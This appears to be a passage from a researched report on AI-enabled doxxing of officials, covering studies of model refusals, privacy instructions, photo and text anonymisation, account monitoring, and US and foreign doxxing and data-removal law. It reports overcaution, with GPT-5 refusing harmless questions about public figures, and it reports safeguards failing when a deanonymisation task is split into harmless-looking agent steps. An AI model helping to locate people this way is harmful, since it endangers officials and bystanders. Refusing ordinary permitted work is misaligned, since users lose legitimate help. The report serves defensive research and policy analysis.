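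Face recognition can also identify the wrong person. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years linked to the technology. Those cases involved police, who have other ways to check a match. Tracing someone is easiest to defend when it starts from a criminal message and investigators confirm the name independently.

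### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a record of how each attacker found the official's address. When someone turns up at an official's home or sends police there, investigators could note whether the attacker got the address from a data broker, a public record, a chatbot, a leak or by following the official home, and whether the attacker had to identify the official first. A few dozen such records would be better evidence of AI's role than a change in the total number of threats. The AI Incident Database and the Impact Project's map could include these details, but both depend largely on news reports, and reporters seldom learn where an address came from.

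If AI matters mainly by making people easier to find, incidents at home should grow fastest among little-known officials and their relatives. If the number of incidents is limited by how many people are motivated to commit them, incidents should rise and fall with news coverage and stay concentrated on officials in prominent cases. Shootings are too rare to test this, because a rise from four a year to six could easily be chance. Swatting calls and unordered deliveries are more common, so tracking them would show the difference sooner.

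Researchers could measure F by recruiting judges, county clerks and poll workers who agree to have volunteers look for their homes. One group of volunteers would use an ordinary search engine, and another would use a search engine and AI. The volunteers would report only to the researchers, who would compare how many homes each group found, how long it took and how often it picked the wrong house. The results would replace the invented values of F with measured ones for each kind of official.

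M and A are harder to measure. Researchers might learn something by interviewing people convicted of threatening officials and asking them whether they had looked for a home address and why they had stopped. Some would lie, but researchers could check their answers against their search histories where investigators have them.

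## Do technical safeguards hold?

Technical safeguards work best when the person running the AI wants them to. In published tests, a short instruction to protect privacy stopped some models from naming anyone, and faint changes to a photo made it much harder to tell where it was taken. But someone trying to find an official chooses the model and its instructions, and may already have an unaltered copy of the photo.

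### Refusals

The most familiar safeguard is for the model to refuse a request. When Chen and colleagues asked models to profile 30 academics who had agreed to take part, the refusal rate depended more on the setup than on the model.

| Setup | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Qwen3 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web access | 70% | 10% | 97% |
| Web search with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Developer's "deep research" mode | 100% | not tested | 0% |
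| The researchers' own agent | 3% | 30% | 17% |

The other models with ordinary web search, including DeepSeek and Perplexity, also answered every request. Models refused most often when they had the least information to reveal. Without web access, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 21 of the 30 requests, and fewer than 7% of the details it gave were correct.

Google's deep-research mode, which runs many searches and writes a report, refused all 30 requests. The same model refused only one when it ran inside the researchers' agent. The safeguard seems to have been part of Google's product rather than the model, so it didn't protect against people who used the model another way.

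These models date from 2024 and 2025. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did decline when Futurism asked them for strangers' home addresses. An address request is easier to recognise as risky than a request for an academic's profile, which might come from a recruiter, a student or a conference organiser.

Safeguards often fail to stop even an explicit request to identify someone. In their InferLink benchmark, Ko and colleagues asked models to find a person who appeared in both a named table and an anonymised one. Each model received 120 such requests, of which Claude 4.5 refused four, o4-mini six and GPT-5 nine.

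Five of GPT-5's nine refusals came from the 20 cases in which the user named a target and the data consisted of places and times. The researchers suspect this combination led to refusals because it looks like tracking. It is also the closest to doxxing, yet GPT-5 complied in 15 of the 20 cases. None of the models refused when the user asked an ordinary business question about the same tables, but they sometimes identified the person anyway.

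Developers' written rules prohibit some uses that their models don't refuse. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid profiling people or compiling their private or sensitive information without authorisation. Anthropic's policy from the same year forbids collecting private information, such as unpublished contact details, without permission. xAI's terms already banned privacy violations when Grok was giving out strangers' addresses. A written rule lets a company close an account after a violation, but it doesn't make the model refuse the request. It is also unclear how such rules apply to an address in a public property record, which anyone may lawfully look up.

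### Refusing too much

Models also refuse harmless questions. In *TOOLSMITH*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents search tools and questions about images. GPT-5 declined some questions about people in the images, even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. The researchers don't report how often this happened, but they counted each refusal as a wrong answer and attribute some of GPT-5's low scores to refusals. On one benchmark, GPT-5 scored 56%, while Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model, scored 63% with the same tools.

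A model that refuses to identify people in photos could also hinder a court reporter checking which judge appears in a press photo. Judges and prosecutors exercise public power, so a model that declined every question about them would obstruct legitimate scrutiny. It would also do little to protect their home addresses, which people-search sites would still sell.

### Telling a model to protect privacy

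Whoever deploys a model can give it a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that apply to every conversation. Wen and Li tested a short one that told models not to identify anyone or help others do so. They used 143 of their fictional interviews, each already solved by at least one of 12 model configurations. Because of this selection, the models' average accuracy without the instruction was 75.1%, well above the results for the full set. With the instruction, it fell to 21.6%.

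Models' responses to the instruction varied widely around the average. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro both went from naming the right person in at least 95% of interviews to naming none. Gemini 3.7 Flash still named the right person in half the interviews. Llama 4 Maverick identified people slightly more often with the instruction (47.6%) than without it (42.7%). More reasoning seemed to help models comply. With the instruction, GPT-5 Mini named 58.0% of people at its minimal reasoning setting and 11.2% at its high one, although without the instruction the extra reasoning had made it better at identifying people.

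Across all models and interviews, 989 answers named nobody, but 58% of them still described the person's job, employer, field or other distinguishing details. In one case, the description was specific enough to use as a search query for the person whose name was withheld.

In 37% of the 989 cases, the person's real name had appeared in the model's search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored zero, but Gemini's searches returned the right name in 62% of interviews and Terra's in 18%. A test that scores only the final answers would rate the two equally safe. If an office logs its AI system's searches, the logs may contain the name.

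Ko and colleagues used a longer, more specific instruction that forbade matching people across tables by shared characteristics. They also measured whether the model still completed the legitimate part of the task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and request | People identified, before → after | Usefulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, harmless question | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| GPT-5, asked to find a named person | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
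| Claude 4.5, harmless question | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Claude 4.5, asked to find a named person | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

The instruction reduced Claude's usefulness by more than half when the user named a target, because Claude also stopped doing legitimate work with the two tables. It reduced usefulness very little for harmless questions. The instruction is therefore a good precaution for an election office that uses AI to analyse anonymous staff reports, since nobody there is trying to unmask anyone and the main danger is doing so by accident.

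### When every step looks harmless

The same kind of instruction failed almost completely in the agent that Chen and colleagues built. They told four models to refuse privacy-related tasks and ran them through four of the agent's steps, from scoring search results to drawing conclusions, with between 389 and 586 trials per step. Three models never refused. GPT-4o failed to complete 6.9% of the trials in the last step, and that figure includes badly formatted answers as well as refusals.

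The most likely explanation is that these models never received the whole task. In the other two studies, the model received the request to identify someone, or all the data needed to do it. In this agent, each call gave the model only a small task, such as judging whether a paragraph was about a certain person. The agent's models were also older than most of those Wen and Li tested, so a current one might detect more.

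Better training could make models more alert to misuse, but it can't fully solve the problem. The test that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts relied on summarising posts, comparing summaries and ranking candidates. Companies use models for the same tasks every day to sort job applications or customer complaints. A model that refused these tasks whenever a person was involved would be useless for much ordinary work.

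An instruction also protects people only if the person deploying the model includes it. An employer or a chatbot company might do so, but someone building an agent to locate a prosecutor would not.

People can instead try adding defences to their own web pages. Chen and colleagues tried to make their agent's model drop its task or record false facts by adding text to the pages the agent read. This worked in at most 0.23% of trials.

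### Altering text before release

Courts, researchers and public offices often remove names from documents before publishing them. Wen and Li tested how well name removal and four stronger methods protected the people in the same 143 interviews. Each method changed only a small part of the text.

| Change to the text | Characters changed | Average accuracy | Most accurate configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
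| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masked names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masked them and paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Paraphrased passages a trained model had picked out | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Removed those passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replaced identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

The last column matters more for someone with a determined enemy, because that enemy will probably use a good model. After masking, at least one configuration could still name the person in 122 of the 143 interviews.

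Masking does little to hide identities because the software looks for names, while most identifying information is in ordinary phrases. A description of someone's role, a project they worked on and the years they spent on it may identify them without naming them.

A made-up example shows how quickly such details narrow the field. Suppose one of the 8,760 local election officials on the Brennan Center's mailing list gives an anonymous interview and mentions an earlier career shared by one official in 20, a type of county shared by one in 30, and a length of service shared by one in 15. If the three details are independent, the expected number of officials who fit all of them is:

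8,760 ÷ (20 × 30 × 15) ≈ 1

Dropping any one of the details leaves between 15 and 29 candidates, which is much safer. But the editor has to realise that the combination is the problem, even though each detail looks harmless alone.

False details worked about as well as removing whole passages and kept the text readable. In 44 interviews, they prevented every configuration from naming the person. They failed in other cases where a detail appeared twice and the researchers had altered only one mention. Some of the reasoning models also identified the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors, and still named the right person.

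Few public bodies could use a method that adds false details to documents. A court can't publish invented facts about a witness, and a false date in a whistleblower's complaint could mislead investigators. Removing distinctive passages is also a problem, because the most distinctive part of a complaint is often the event it reports.

Choosing which passages to remove takes some skill, and AI can help. Wen and Li trained the small open-weight model in the table on records of successful attacks on other interviews, including what the agents had searched for. It marked 2.7% of the text as risky, and 77% of what it marked matched the choices of a larger model that had seen the attacks on the test interviews. The untrained version marked three times as much text, and only 20% of that matched. An office about to release interviews with judges could more simply run an identification test on its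 draft, because it already knows who the interviewees are.

### Altering photos

*GeoShield*, by Liu, Jia and colleagues, makes changes to a photo that are meant to be too faint for people to notice but that disrupt a model's ability to tell where it was taken. It shifts each pixel's brightness values, which range from 0 to 255, by at most eight.

The software first has a vision-language model describe the photo without mentioning anything geographic, and treats whatever else the photo contains as its geographic content. A model also lists telltale objects, such as street signs, and a detection tool finds them in the picture. Over 200 rounds, the software adjusts the pixels so that image-reading programs detect less of the geographic content but still recognise the scene. It has no access to the internals of commercial models, so it calculates the changes using three openly available image-reading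 programs and relies on those changes working on commercial models too.

The effect carried over, but unevenly. On 1,602 street views, the share that GPT-4o placed within 1 km of the right spot fell from 7.3% to 1.1%, and Claude 3.5's share fell from 4.9% to 0.1%. Gemini 2.5's share fell less, from 8.7% to 4.7%. On a set of about 3,000 photos, many from Flickr, Gemini's share fell from 18.2% to 10.4%. The protection still worked after blurring and after the compression that websites apply to uploads.

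The difference between models matters a good deal for a family that posts often. If the chances for each photo were independent, GPT-4o would have a 53% chance of locating at least one of ten unprotected street views to within 1 km, and a 10% chance if the photos were protected. For Gemini 2.5, protection would lower the chance only from 60% to 38%.

An official would also have to protect photos against models that don't exist yet, because a picture posted today stays available. Liu and colleagues tested only models that are now more than a year old. Their method can't protect photos that other people have already published. Cropping out a street sign is simpler and removes that clue for every model.

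### Limiting how precisely a model answers

A developer can instead let its model discuss a photo but stop it from giving an exact location. Yang and colleagues tested how well models judge how much location detail to reveal. For each of 1,200 photos, human annotators decided whether a model should withhold the location, name only the city or country, or give the exact place. They considered factors such as whether a face was visible and whether the person sharing the photo seemed to want the place known.

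The best model, o3, matched the human decisions 49.7% of the time, compared with about 33% for picking one of the three options at random. GPT-5's answers were too precise for nearly half the photos and too vague for 7.1%. Claude Sonnet 4's were too precise for 11.5% and too vague for 39.2%.

GPT-5 gave a location for 83.5% of the photos whose location the annotators wanted withheld, compared with 20.4% for Claude. Claude's caution made it less useful, as it placed only 10.1% of all the photos within 1 km of their true location, compared with 28.7% for GPT-5.

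The gap widened when the researchers tried to manipulate the models. GPT-5's rate of over-precise answers rose to 61.1%, while Claude's was 9.6%. A developer can therefore train a model to hold back under pressure, though this makes it less helpful. GPT-5's rate of over-precise answers also fell by 24.9% when Yang and colleagues showed it three similar photos along with the decisions humans had made about them.

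The study provides little evidence about officials' homes, because only about 30 of the 1,200 photos mainly showed a private space, such as a garden or a room. A model may also treat a picture of an empty back garden as harmless if it has no information that a judge lives there.

A simpler safeguard is to never let a model name a location more precise than a city. Yang and colleagues object that this also blocks harmless questions about landmarks. But it would remove almost everything useful to someone targeting a judge, because they already know which city the court is in. It would do less for an official who has moved away after a threat, because the new city may be what the attacker is trying to find out.

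### Models that nobody supervises

Refusals, product limits and account monitoring all depend on a company controlling access to the model. Once people download an open-weight model, its developer can't see their requests, change the instructions or withdraw their copies.

In Wen and Li's tests, two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the most accurate at identifying people. On the 143 selected interviews, each named 97.2% of the people, the same as Gemini 3.7 Flash. A privacy instruction cut Kimi K3's rate to 7.0%, but that drop depended on the researchers including it.

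Stricter rules at the big AI companies would therefore mainly stop people who use whatever chatbot is on their phone. That could still help a lot, because many people who threaten officials act in anger and have no technical skill, and running a large model privately takes powerful hardware or a hired server. An extremist group or a foreign government would have much less trouble running one.

### Monitoring accounts

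A company that runs a model as a service can look at all of a customer's requests together. This partly addresses the problem of harmless-looking steps, because 500 summaries that each seem ordinary can look suspicious when they all concern county election officials.

The evidence that monitoring works comes from cases that companies chose to publish. OpenAI found the fake consultancy that was approaching US officials, and Anthropic found the hacker with the doxxing platform and told the Florida sheriff's office about the alleged threats. These cases show that monitoring sometimes succeeds, but not how often, because nobody can count the cases that companies missed. The hacker was using AI access stolen from other customers, so closing the account that made the requests could have punished a victim.

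Monitoring is much weaker against someone who looks up one address. Suppose a million people a week ask a chatbot where somebody lives, and 20 of them mean harm. A monitor that catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 16 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones, including process servers, old friends and people sending wedding invitations. No company could investigate them all, and passing their names to the police would create another privacy problem.

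AI companies are more likely to detect misuse when the request itself contains a threat, as the messages in the Florida case allegedly did, or when one account works through a long list of people. Profiling 8,760 election officials with Gemini at the rate Chen and colleagues measured would use about 5 billion tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure text. Many businesses use that much, so the volume alone wouldn't reveal the misuse, but the list of names might.

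### Limiting access to data

Websites can also make their data harder to collect by capping how many pages one visitor may load, blocking automated visits or refusing bulk downloads. The case for these limits is strongest when an attacker needs to search a whole population. For example, nobody could repeat the LinkedIn test on a forum that prevented them from collecting its users' posts.

None of these studies measured how well such limits work, but their results suggest where limits would fail. Chen and colleagues' agent used about 13 web pages per person with Gemini, slightly fewer than the 15 that the doctoral students used. A cap that lets people browse normally would not stop an agent from reading 13 pages.

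Search services may be a better place to intervene, because even someone running an open-weight model usually needs a search service. When Wen and Li took search away, the share of interviews in which the model gave a confident answer fell from 39.4% to 12.3% for Kimi K3 and from 35.2% to 5.6% for GLM-5.3 Flash. More than 93% of the remaining confident answers were correct, because the models had learned about those people in training.

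A model may know a good deal about a federal judge without searching, but it is unlikely to have learned anything about a poll worker. A search company that spotted and blocked attempts to identify people would therefore protect obscure officials better than famous ones. But like AI developers, it would have difficulty telling which requests are malicious, since most searches for a person's name are innocent.

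Organisations that publish pages can take much simpler steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that they use initials in announcements that don't need full names, and strip hidden data from files. They didn't test how much either step would shrink a profile. Among the files their agent collected, 15 of 49 PDFs recorded an author and the software used, and seven of 49 images held data such as the photographer, camera model or location. If an election office publishes an unsigned report, the file's properties may include the name of the employee who wrote it, and clearing that field takes a few seconds.

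## Can the law punish publishing an official's home address?

In the United States, publishing a federal official's home address is a crime only if the person posting it means to threaten or intimidate the official, or help someone commit violence against them. Posting a true address without that aim is usually lawful, because American courts strongly protect the publication of accurate, legally obtained information. Several other countries have broader offences.

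### The federal offence

Since 2008, 18 U.S.C. § 119 has protected the home addresses and personal contact details of federal officials and their immediate families, but not those of most state and local officials. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly made the information public and either intended to threaten, intimidate or incite a violent crime against the person, or intended and knew that someone would use the information to threaten, intimidate or help commit a violent crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

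This offence requires that the information become public, so someone who finds a judge's address and uses it only for a swatting call doesn't commit it, though the call breaks other laws. Someone who sends the address privately to one accomplice probably doesn't commit it either.

Gregory Curcio's case shows the kind of evidence that proves intent. In February 2025 he wrote a Facebook post that called an ICE lawyer an agent, gave her home address and told others to "swat" her there, according to the Justice Department's *Santa Monica Man Arrested on Federal Criminal Complaint*. He repeated the address and the instruction on a second account. The lawyer had never met him, but she told investigators that he had harassed one of her relatives for years. MyNewsLA reported that he pleaded guilty in June 2026 and that the judge sentenced him that August.

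Kyle Edwards of North Carolina also provided evidence of his intent in his own posts. In April 2025 he posted a Supreme Court justice's correct home address on his social media account, along with partial or outdated details about where two other justices lived. The same day he wrote that justices should "think again" if they thought their families were safe, according to the Justice Department's *Man Pleads Guilty to “Doxxing” Home Address*. He pleaded guilty in May 2026. Without the surrounding posts, prosecutors would have had very little evidence of why he published the address.

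### The wrong house, and addresses already online

On August 28, 2025, three masked women followed an off-duty ICE officer home from a federal building in Los Angeles and livestreamed the trip. One read out an address about 100 feet from his and told viewers to "come on down", according to the IRS's *Riverside and Colorado women found guilty of stalking ICE officer* (2026). Several people in masks then arrived outside his home.

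Prosecutors charged the women with publishing the officer's address and conspiring to do so. They dropped the publishing charge because the address belonged to a neighbour, as Border and Mpare (2026) acknowledge in *Government's Omnibus Partial Opposition to Defendants' Motions to Dismiss the Indictment*. In February 2026 a jury acquitted all three of conspiracy but convicted two of stalking. In June their lawyers asked the judge to overturn the convictions on free-speech grounds, according to Law360's *Constitution Shields Livestreamed ICE Agent Chase, Attys Say*.

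Section 119 therefore does little about one of the worst risks of careless searching, that hostile strangers go to the wrong house, because the neighbour is not a federal official and the official's own address has not been published.

The lawyers also disagreed about whether someone can "make" an address public when it is already online. Choi and Coit (2026) wrote in *Defendant Ashleigh Brown's Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss the Indictment* that the officer's address was available through simple internet searches and government records. They argued that making something public means causing it to become public, so repeating a listed address is not a crime. Otherwise, they wrote, a person with the wrong motive could break the law by saying that the president lives at 1600 Pennsylvania Avenue.

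Border and Mpare read the phrase as meaning "publicize". They gave the example of a judge's daughter who posts a photo of the family outside their home with the mailbox visible. Under the defence's reading, someone who later posted the judge's address as a threat would escape prosecution because of the daughter's photo.

The conspiracy charge reached a jury, so the judge evidently did not dismiss it, but no appeals court seems to have settled the question. The answer matters a great deal for AI because most of what a chatbot finds is already on a people-search site or in a public record, and under the defence's reading Section 119 would cover little of it. A previously unpublished address that AI worked out from family photos would count as newly public under either reading.

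### How often prosecutors use it

Queally reports in *LA feds ramp up use of 'doxxing' charges* that federal prosecutors brought the charge only five times between President Trump's re-election and early March 2026, all in Los Angeles. That count seems to omit the alleged Terrorgram associate whom prosecutors charged in July 2025 with doxxing federal officials, and it predates Edwards's guilty plea. Adding both gives about seven cases in a year and a half. By comparison, CBS News counted 126 people charged with threatening federal or top state officials in 2025 alone.

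Homeland Security leaders promised in July 2025 to prosecute people who had doxxed ICE officers in Portland, Oregon, but prosecutors had charged nobody by mid-October, according to *ICE promised doxing cases against Portland ‘anarchists.’ Months later, no charges filed* (Nanguneri, 2025). Legal experts thought free-speech problems might explain the delay. Another explanation is that officials often use "doxxing" to mean naming an officer, which Section 119 doesn't cover.

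Prosecutors may sometimes bring stalking charges instead. A lawyer for one of the women in Los Angeles told Queally that the federal stalking law is vague and violations are much easier to prove. He and others fear prosecutors will use it against people who follow ICE vehicles to find and protest raids, which the women said they had been trying to do.

### State laws and a federal bill

State laws could protect the officials whom Section 119 leaves out, but their coverage is uneven. Lurie's *The Construction of Doxxing in Judicial Opinions* (2026) identifies 14 state anti-doxxing laws enacted between 2010 and 2024. Twelve create crimes, mostly misdemeanours, while Oregon and Nevada only let victims sue. Hudson's *Is doxxing illegal?*, an explainer for the free-speech group FIRE, describes others in Alabama, Illinois and Washington.

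State laws differ in whom they protect and what prosecutors must show. Colorado gives extra protection to judges, prosecutors, teachers and health workers, among others. Minnesota's law covers only law-enforcement officials, so it would not apply to someone who posted the address of a state legislator such as Melissa Hortman. In California and Arizona, prosecutors must show that the person posting intended both to frighten the victim and to have other people act on the information. In Alabama, they must show that someone harassed or harmed the victim.

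Nobody seems to know how often states enforce these laws. Lurie notes that many are recent and that data may not exist yet. She also collected 82 court opinions from 2015 to 2024 that mention doxxing, but they are a poor measure of enforcement because only eight came from state courts, many concerned something else, and cases that end in a plea or settlement often produce no published opinion.

The Protecting Law Enforcement from Doxxing Act, which Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced in June 2025, would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name in order to obstruct a criminal investigation or immigration operation. It would apply to people who unmask ICE officers, but it would also bring criminal law much closer to covering ordinary reporting. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

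### Why courts protect true information

The leading case is *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979). Two West Virginia newspapers named a 14-year-old accused of killing a classmate after learning his name from witnesses, police and a prosecutor at the scene. State law made it a crime for newspapers to name a young defendant without a court's permission. The Supreme Court struck down the penalty. It held that a state can't punish a newspaper for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance unless the punishment serves "a state interest of the highest order". Protecting the boy's anonymity was not enough, and the law didn't achieve that because broadcasters could still name him.

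*Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989) involved a harm closer to doxxing. A newspaper printed a rape victim's full name, which a reporter had copied from a police report in the department's press room. The woman testified that a man had phoned her mother and threatened to rape her again, and that she had moved house. A jury awarded her $100,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award, partly because the police had released the name themselves and could have protected her by leaving it out of the report. The Court declined to hold that the Constitution always protects true statements, so a narrower law could survive.

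The federal appeals court in *Ostergren v. Cuccinelli* (2010) applied similar reasoning to public records online. Betty Ostergren, a Virginia privacy campaigner, posted land records containing officials' Social Security numbers to protest the state's failure to remove the numbers before putting such records on the web. The court held that Virginia could not punish her for posting the records while its court clerks were making them available. A state would face the same objection if it tried to prosecute someone for copying a judge's address from a deed published by the county.

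Unlike in those cases, the central issue in *Brayshaw v. City of Tallahassee* (2010) was the publication of a home address. Robert Brayshaw posted a police officer's address and phone number, along with criticism of her conduct, on a website for rating police. Police arrested him under a Florida law against publishing an officer's address or phone number maliciously and with intent to intimidate or obstruct. A federal judge struck down the law. He ruled that publishing an address, "even with intent to intimidate", is not a true threat (a serious expression of intent to commit violence). A federal court in Washington state had reached the same result in *Sheehan v. Gregoire* (2003).

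A judge also sided with the publisher in *Publius v. Boyer-Vine* (2017). After California tightened its gun laws in 2016, a blogger writing as "Publius" posted the home addresses and phone numbers of 40 state legislators who had voted for the changes. The legislature's lawyers told his web host to remove them, under a state law that let officials demand removal. The judge treated the demand as state action because a government office had made it on the legislators' behalf, Courthouse News reported. He temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law against the blogger, who had taken the details from public sources and published them as political protest.

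That ruling is harder to defend on accountability grounds, because nobody needs to know where 40 legislators live to judge how they voted. But sometimes an official's address is itself newsworthy. Hudson gives the example of reporters who published addresses and photos of Eric Adams's properties during his 2021 campaign for mayor of New York, while investigating whether he lived in the city. A flat ban on publishing officials' addresses would also cover that reporting.

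Hudson argues that laws against threats, incitement and harassment already cover most harmful conduct. They don't fully cover calmly posting an address in a forum full of people making threats, and judges differ over how much of the setting to consider. Lurie contrasts two cases. In *United States v. Cook* (2020), a federal judge in Mississippi looked mainly at the defendant's words and dismissed stalking charges against him. He had posted a law officer's address and relatives' names and written, "God willing I'm going to take them out." In *D.S. v. T.M.* (2023), a Massachusetts court upheld a harassment order against a woman who had filmed a man's home and announced his name and address, and it also considered her incessant earlier messages to him.

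The women's lawyers used *Brayshaw* and *Sheehan* to challenge Section 119 itself. Choi and Coit argue that a threat depends on what a message conveys to other people, whereas a person can violate Section 119 by publishing a bare address with a hidden motive. Border and Mpare reply that courts can save the law by reading "threaten" and "intimidate" to mean true threats. No court has struck the section down, but Choi and Coit say that none has upheld it either.

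Curcio and Edwards would probably lose under either view, because Curcio told people to swat his victim and Edwards posted threats alongside the address. The law is most vulnerable when someone posts only an address, which is also the easiest kind of post to produce in bulk with AI.

### Other countries

The offences below apply to anyone's personal data, not just officials'.

| Place | What prosecutors must show | Maximum prison term |
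|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (since 2024) | Aim to frighten the person, cause serious nuisance or seriously hinder their work | Two years, or a third more if the victim is, for example, a politician, judge, journalist or police officer |
| Germany (since 2021) | Spreading the data in a way suited and intended to expose the person to certain crimes | Two years, or three if the data was not generally accessible |
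| Australia (since 2024) | Publishing in a way that reasonable people would find menacing or harassing | Six years, or seven if the target was a group defined by, for example, race or religion |
| Hong Kong (since 2021) | Intent to cause harm such as harassment, or recklessness about it | Two years, or five if harm results |

Germany's offence resolves the dispute in the Los Angeles case by making it a crime to spread even a publicly available address in a way that exposes the person to danger. The maximum sentence is lower than for an address that is not publicly available. The Dutch offence also covers obtaining the data for one of the forbidden purposes, so police need not wait for publication.

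Hong Kong's privacy commissioner can also order platforms to remove posts, and had ordered the removal of more than 25,000 messages by the end of 2023. Many of these cases do not involve officials. The first person jailed under the law, in December 2022, had doxxed a former girlfriend.

The law, however, grew out of the 2019 protests, when people published personal details of police officers and their families. Critics feared that the authorities would use it to shield the police, and an industry group representing Google, Facebook and Twitter warned that it could expose their local staff to prosecution. The Dutch wording carries a similar risk, since good investigative reporting can seriously hinder a minister's work. Prosecutors must prove that hindering the minister was the aim, which protects most journalists from conviction but not necessarily from investigation.

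### When an AI system supplies the address

Section 119 covers what a person publishes and why, regardless of how they found it, so a user who posts an address found by a chatbot is in the same legal position as one who found it in a phone book. Asking for the address and keeping the answer is not an offence under Section 119. In the Netherlands, a person who asked a chatbot for a judge's address in order to frighten the judge might have committed a crime even without publishing it.

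AI developers are unlikely to be guilty under Section 119. A model's private answer to one user probably doesn't make the address "publicly available", and the company would have to intend the threat or the violence. Border and Mpare, citing the Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Hansen* (2023), explain that aiding someone else's crime also requires intent to further it. Someone who built a search tool especially for doxxing officials, as the French-speaking hacker in Anthropic's report did for political organisations, would be much easier to prosecute than a general chatbot's developer.

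An injured official could try suing the AI developer instead. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most lawsuits over content that other people provide. It might cover a chatbot that only displays a people-search listing, but a profile that a model wrote from a dozen pages is harder to call someone else's content, and the courts have not settled the question. The developer could also argue that the chatbot's answer is protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was speech.

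No court appears to have held an AI developer liable for giving out an official's address. The nearest American precedents concern false statements. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as accused of embezzlement, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes. If a chatbot gave a bystander's address as a judge's and the bystander sued, the developer might raise the same defence.

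European data-protection law is a better fit because regulators can act against a company for handling personal data unlawfully without having to prove that it meant harm. In the United States, the closest equivalents are laws such as New Jersey's Daniel's Law, which let certain officials demand the removal of their details. Whether these laws apply to a model's answers is a separate question from whether the person who asked committed a crime.

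### What punishment can't reach

Prosecution is slow compared with the spread of a post. Police arrested Curcio seven months after he published the address, and a court sentenced him 11 months after that. Edwards pleaded guilty 13 months after his post. In the meantime, anyone who saw the addresses could copy or use them.

Both men were also easy to catch, since Edwards used his own account and Curcio's quarrel with the lawyer's family went back years. A careful person would use an anonymous account, which investigators can often trace only with the platform's help. Courts may block that help when the posts look like criticism. According to NOTUS, a judge temporarily blocked Meta from identifying a user to the Trump administration. This check protects ordinary critics of ICE, but it may also delay the investigation of a real threat.

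Foreign posters are even harder to punish. The FBI attributed the "Enemies of the People" website to Iran in 2020, but American police can't arrest people there. Hacking groups post in bulk. The Record's *North Carolina man pleads guilty to doxxing Supreme Court justices* notes that a group called the Com reportedly published data on hundreds of US government officials in a single month. If one member were charged, everyone else would still have the files.

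Even within the United States, a civil lawsuit can fail because the defendant lives in another state. A court can usually hear a case against an out-of-state defendant only if that person had enough contact with the court's state, and 17 of the 82 opinions Lurie studied dealt with this problem. After the 2017 car attack on protesters in Charlottesville, internet users wrongly named a Michigan man as the driver and posted his family's address. A Michigan court let the family's lawsuit against people in other states proceed. But when Kentucky high-school students sued over a viral doxxing campaign, the courts dismissed the case because the defendants lacked enough connection to Kentucky.

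The law can still deter people who post in anger under their own names, and a conviction can stop a persistent harasser like Curcio. But much of what doxxers do before publishing is lawful. In *Doxxing Safety Pt I*, Barnett (2026) blames the lack of comprehensive privacy legislation for leaving people to protect themselves.

A trial can add to the exposure. The ICE officer in Los Angeles had moved his family away before he testified. The women had not announced his name or address on their livestream, but both then became part of the public court record. "They doxxed their own agent by proceeding to trial," Robert Bernstein, who represented the woman acquitted of all charges, told Queally.

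## Does removing officials' data from the web work?

Removing an address from the web probably stops some casual searchers, but nobody has published evidence of how many. The federal courts have deleted millions of items about judges but have not shown how often a stranger can still find a judge's home. In independent tests, commercial removal services left many listings online. Still, officials can use removal before anyone has threatened them, which is a clear advantage over prosecution.

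### Who can demand removal

The two main American laws are named after Daniel Anderl, Judge Esther Salas's murdered son. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law in November 2020, and Congress passed the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act in December 2022.

| | Anderl Act (federal) | Daniel's Law (New Jersey) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may demand removal | Current, senior, recalled and retired federal judges, for themselves and immediate family | Current and former judges, prosecutors, police officers and child-protection investigators, and immediate family living with them |
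| What they can remove | Ten kinds of personal detail, including home addresses and phone numbers | Home addresses and unpublished home phone numbers |
| From whom | Government agencies, data brokers and anyone else who posts the details online | Any person or business, with a separate process for government records |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 10 business days |
| Penalty | For knowingly breaking a court order: up to $4,000 for an agency, actual damages for others, plus legal costs | At least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees, and punitive damages for wilful or reckless violations |

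The federal deadline is shorter, but New Jersey's penalty is much stronger. If a website ignores a federal judge's request, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts can seek a court order through the Justice Department. The website owes money only if it then knowingly disobeys that order, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 28, §5934*. Even then, it owes damages only for harm the judge can prove, which is hard to do if no attacker has used the listing. In New Jersey, a company that ignores a request can owe $1,000 as soon as the ten-day deadline passes.

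The federal act also bars data brokers from knowingly selling judges' details. Its definition of a data broker leaves out consumer reporting agencies, such as credit bureaus, according to their trade association, CDIA. The act exempts news and other speech on matters of public concern, but Daniel's Law does not.

### The fight over Daniel's Law

New Jersey's legislators toughened the law as they amended it. The 2020 version allowed damages only if a reasonable person would have expected the disclosure to expose someone to harassment or harm. In 2022 they dropped that condition and required officials to send a written notice first. The law now also lets officials transfer their claims to someone else, which makes mass lawsuits practical.

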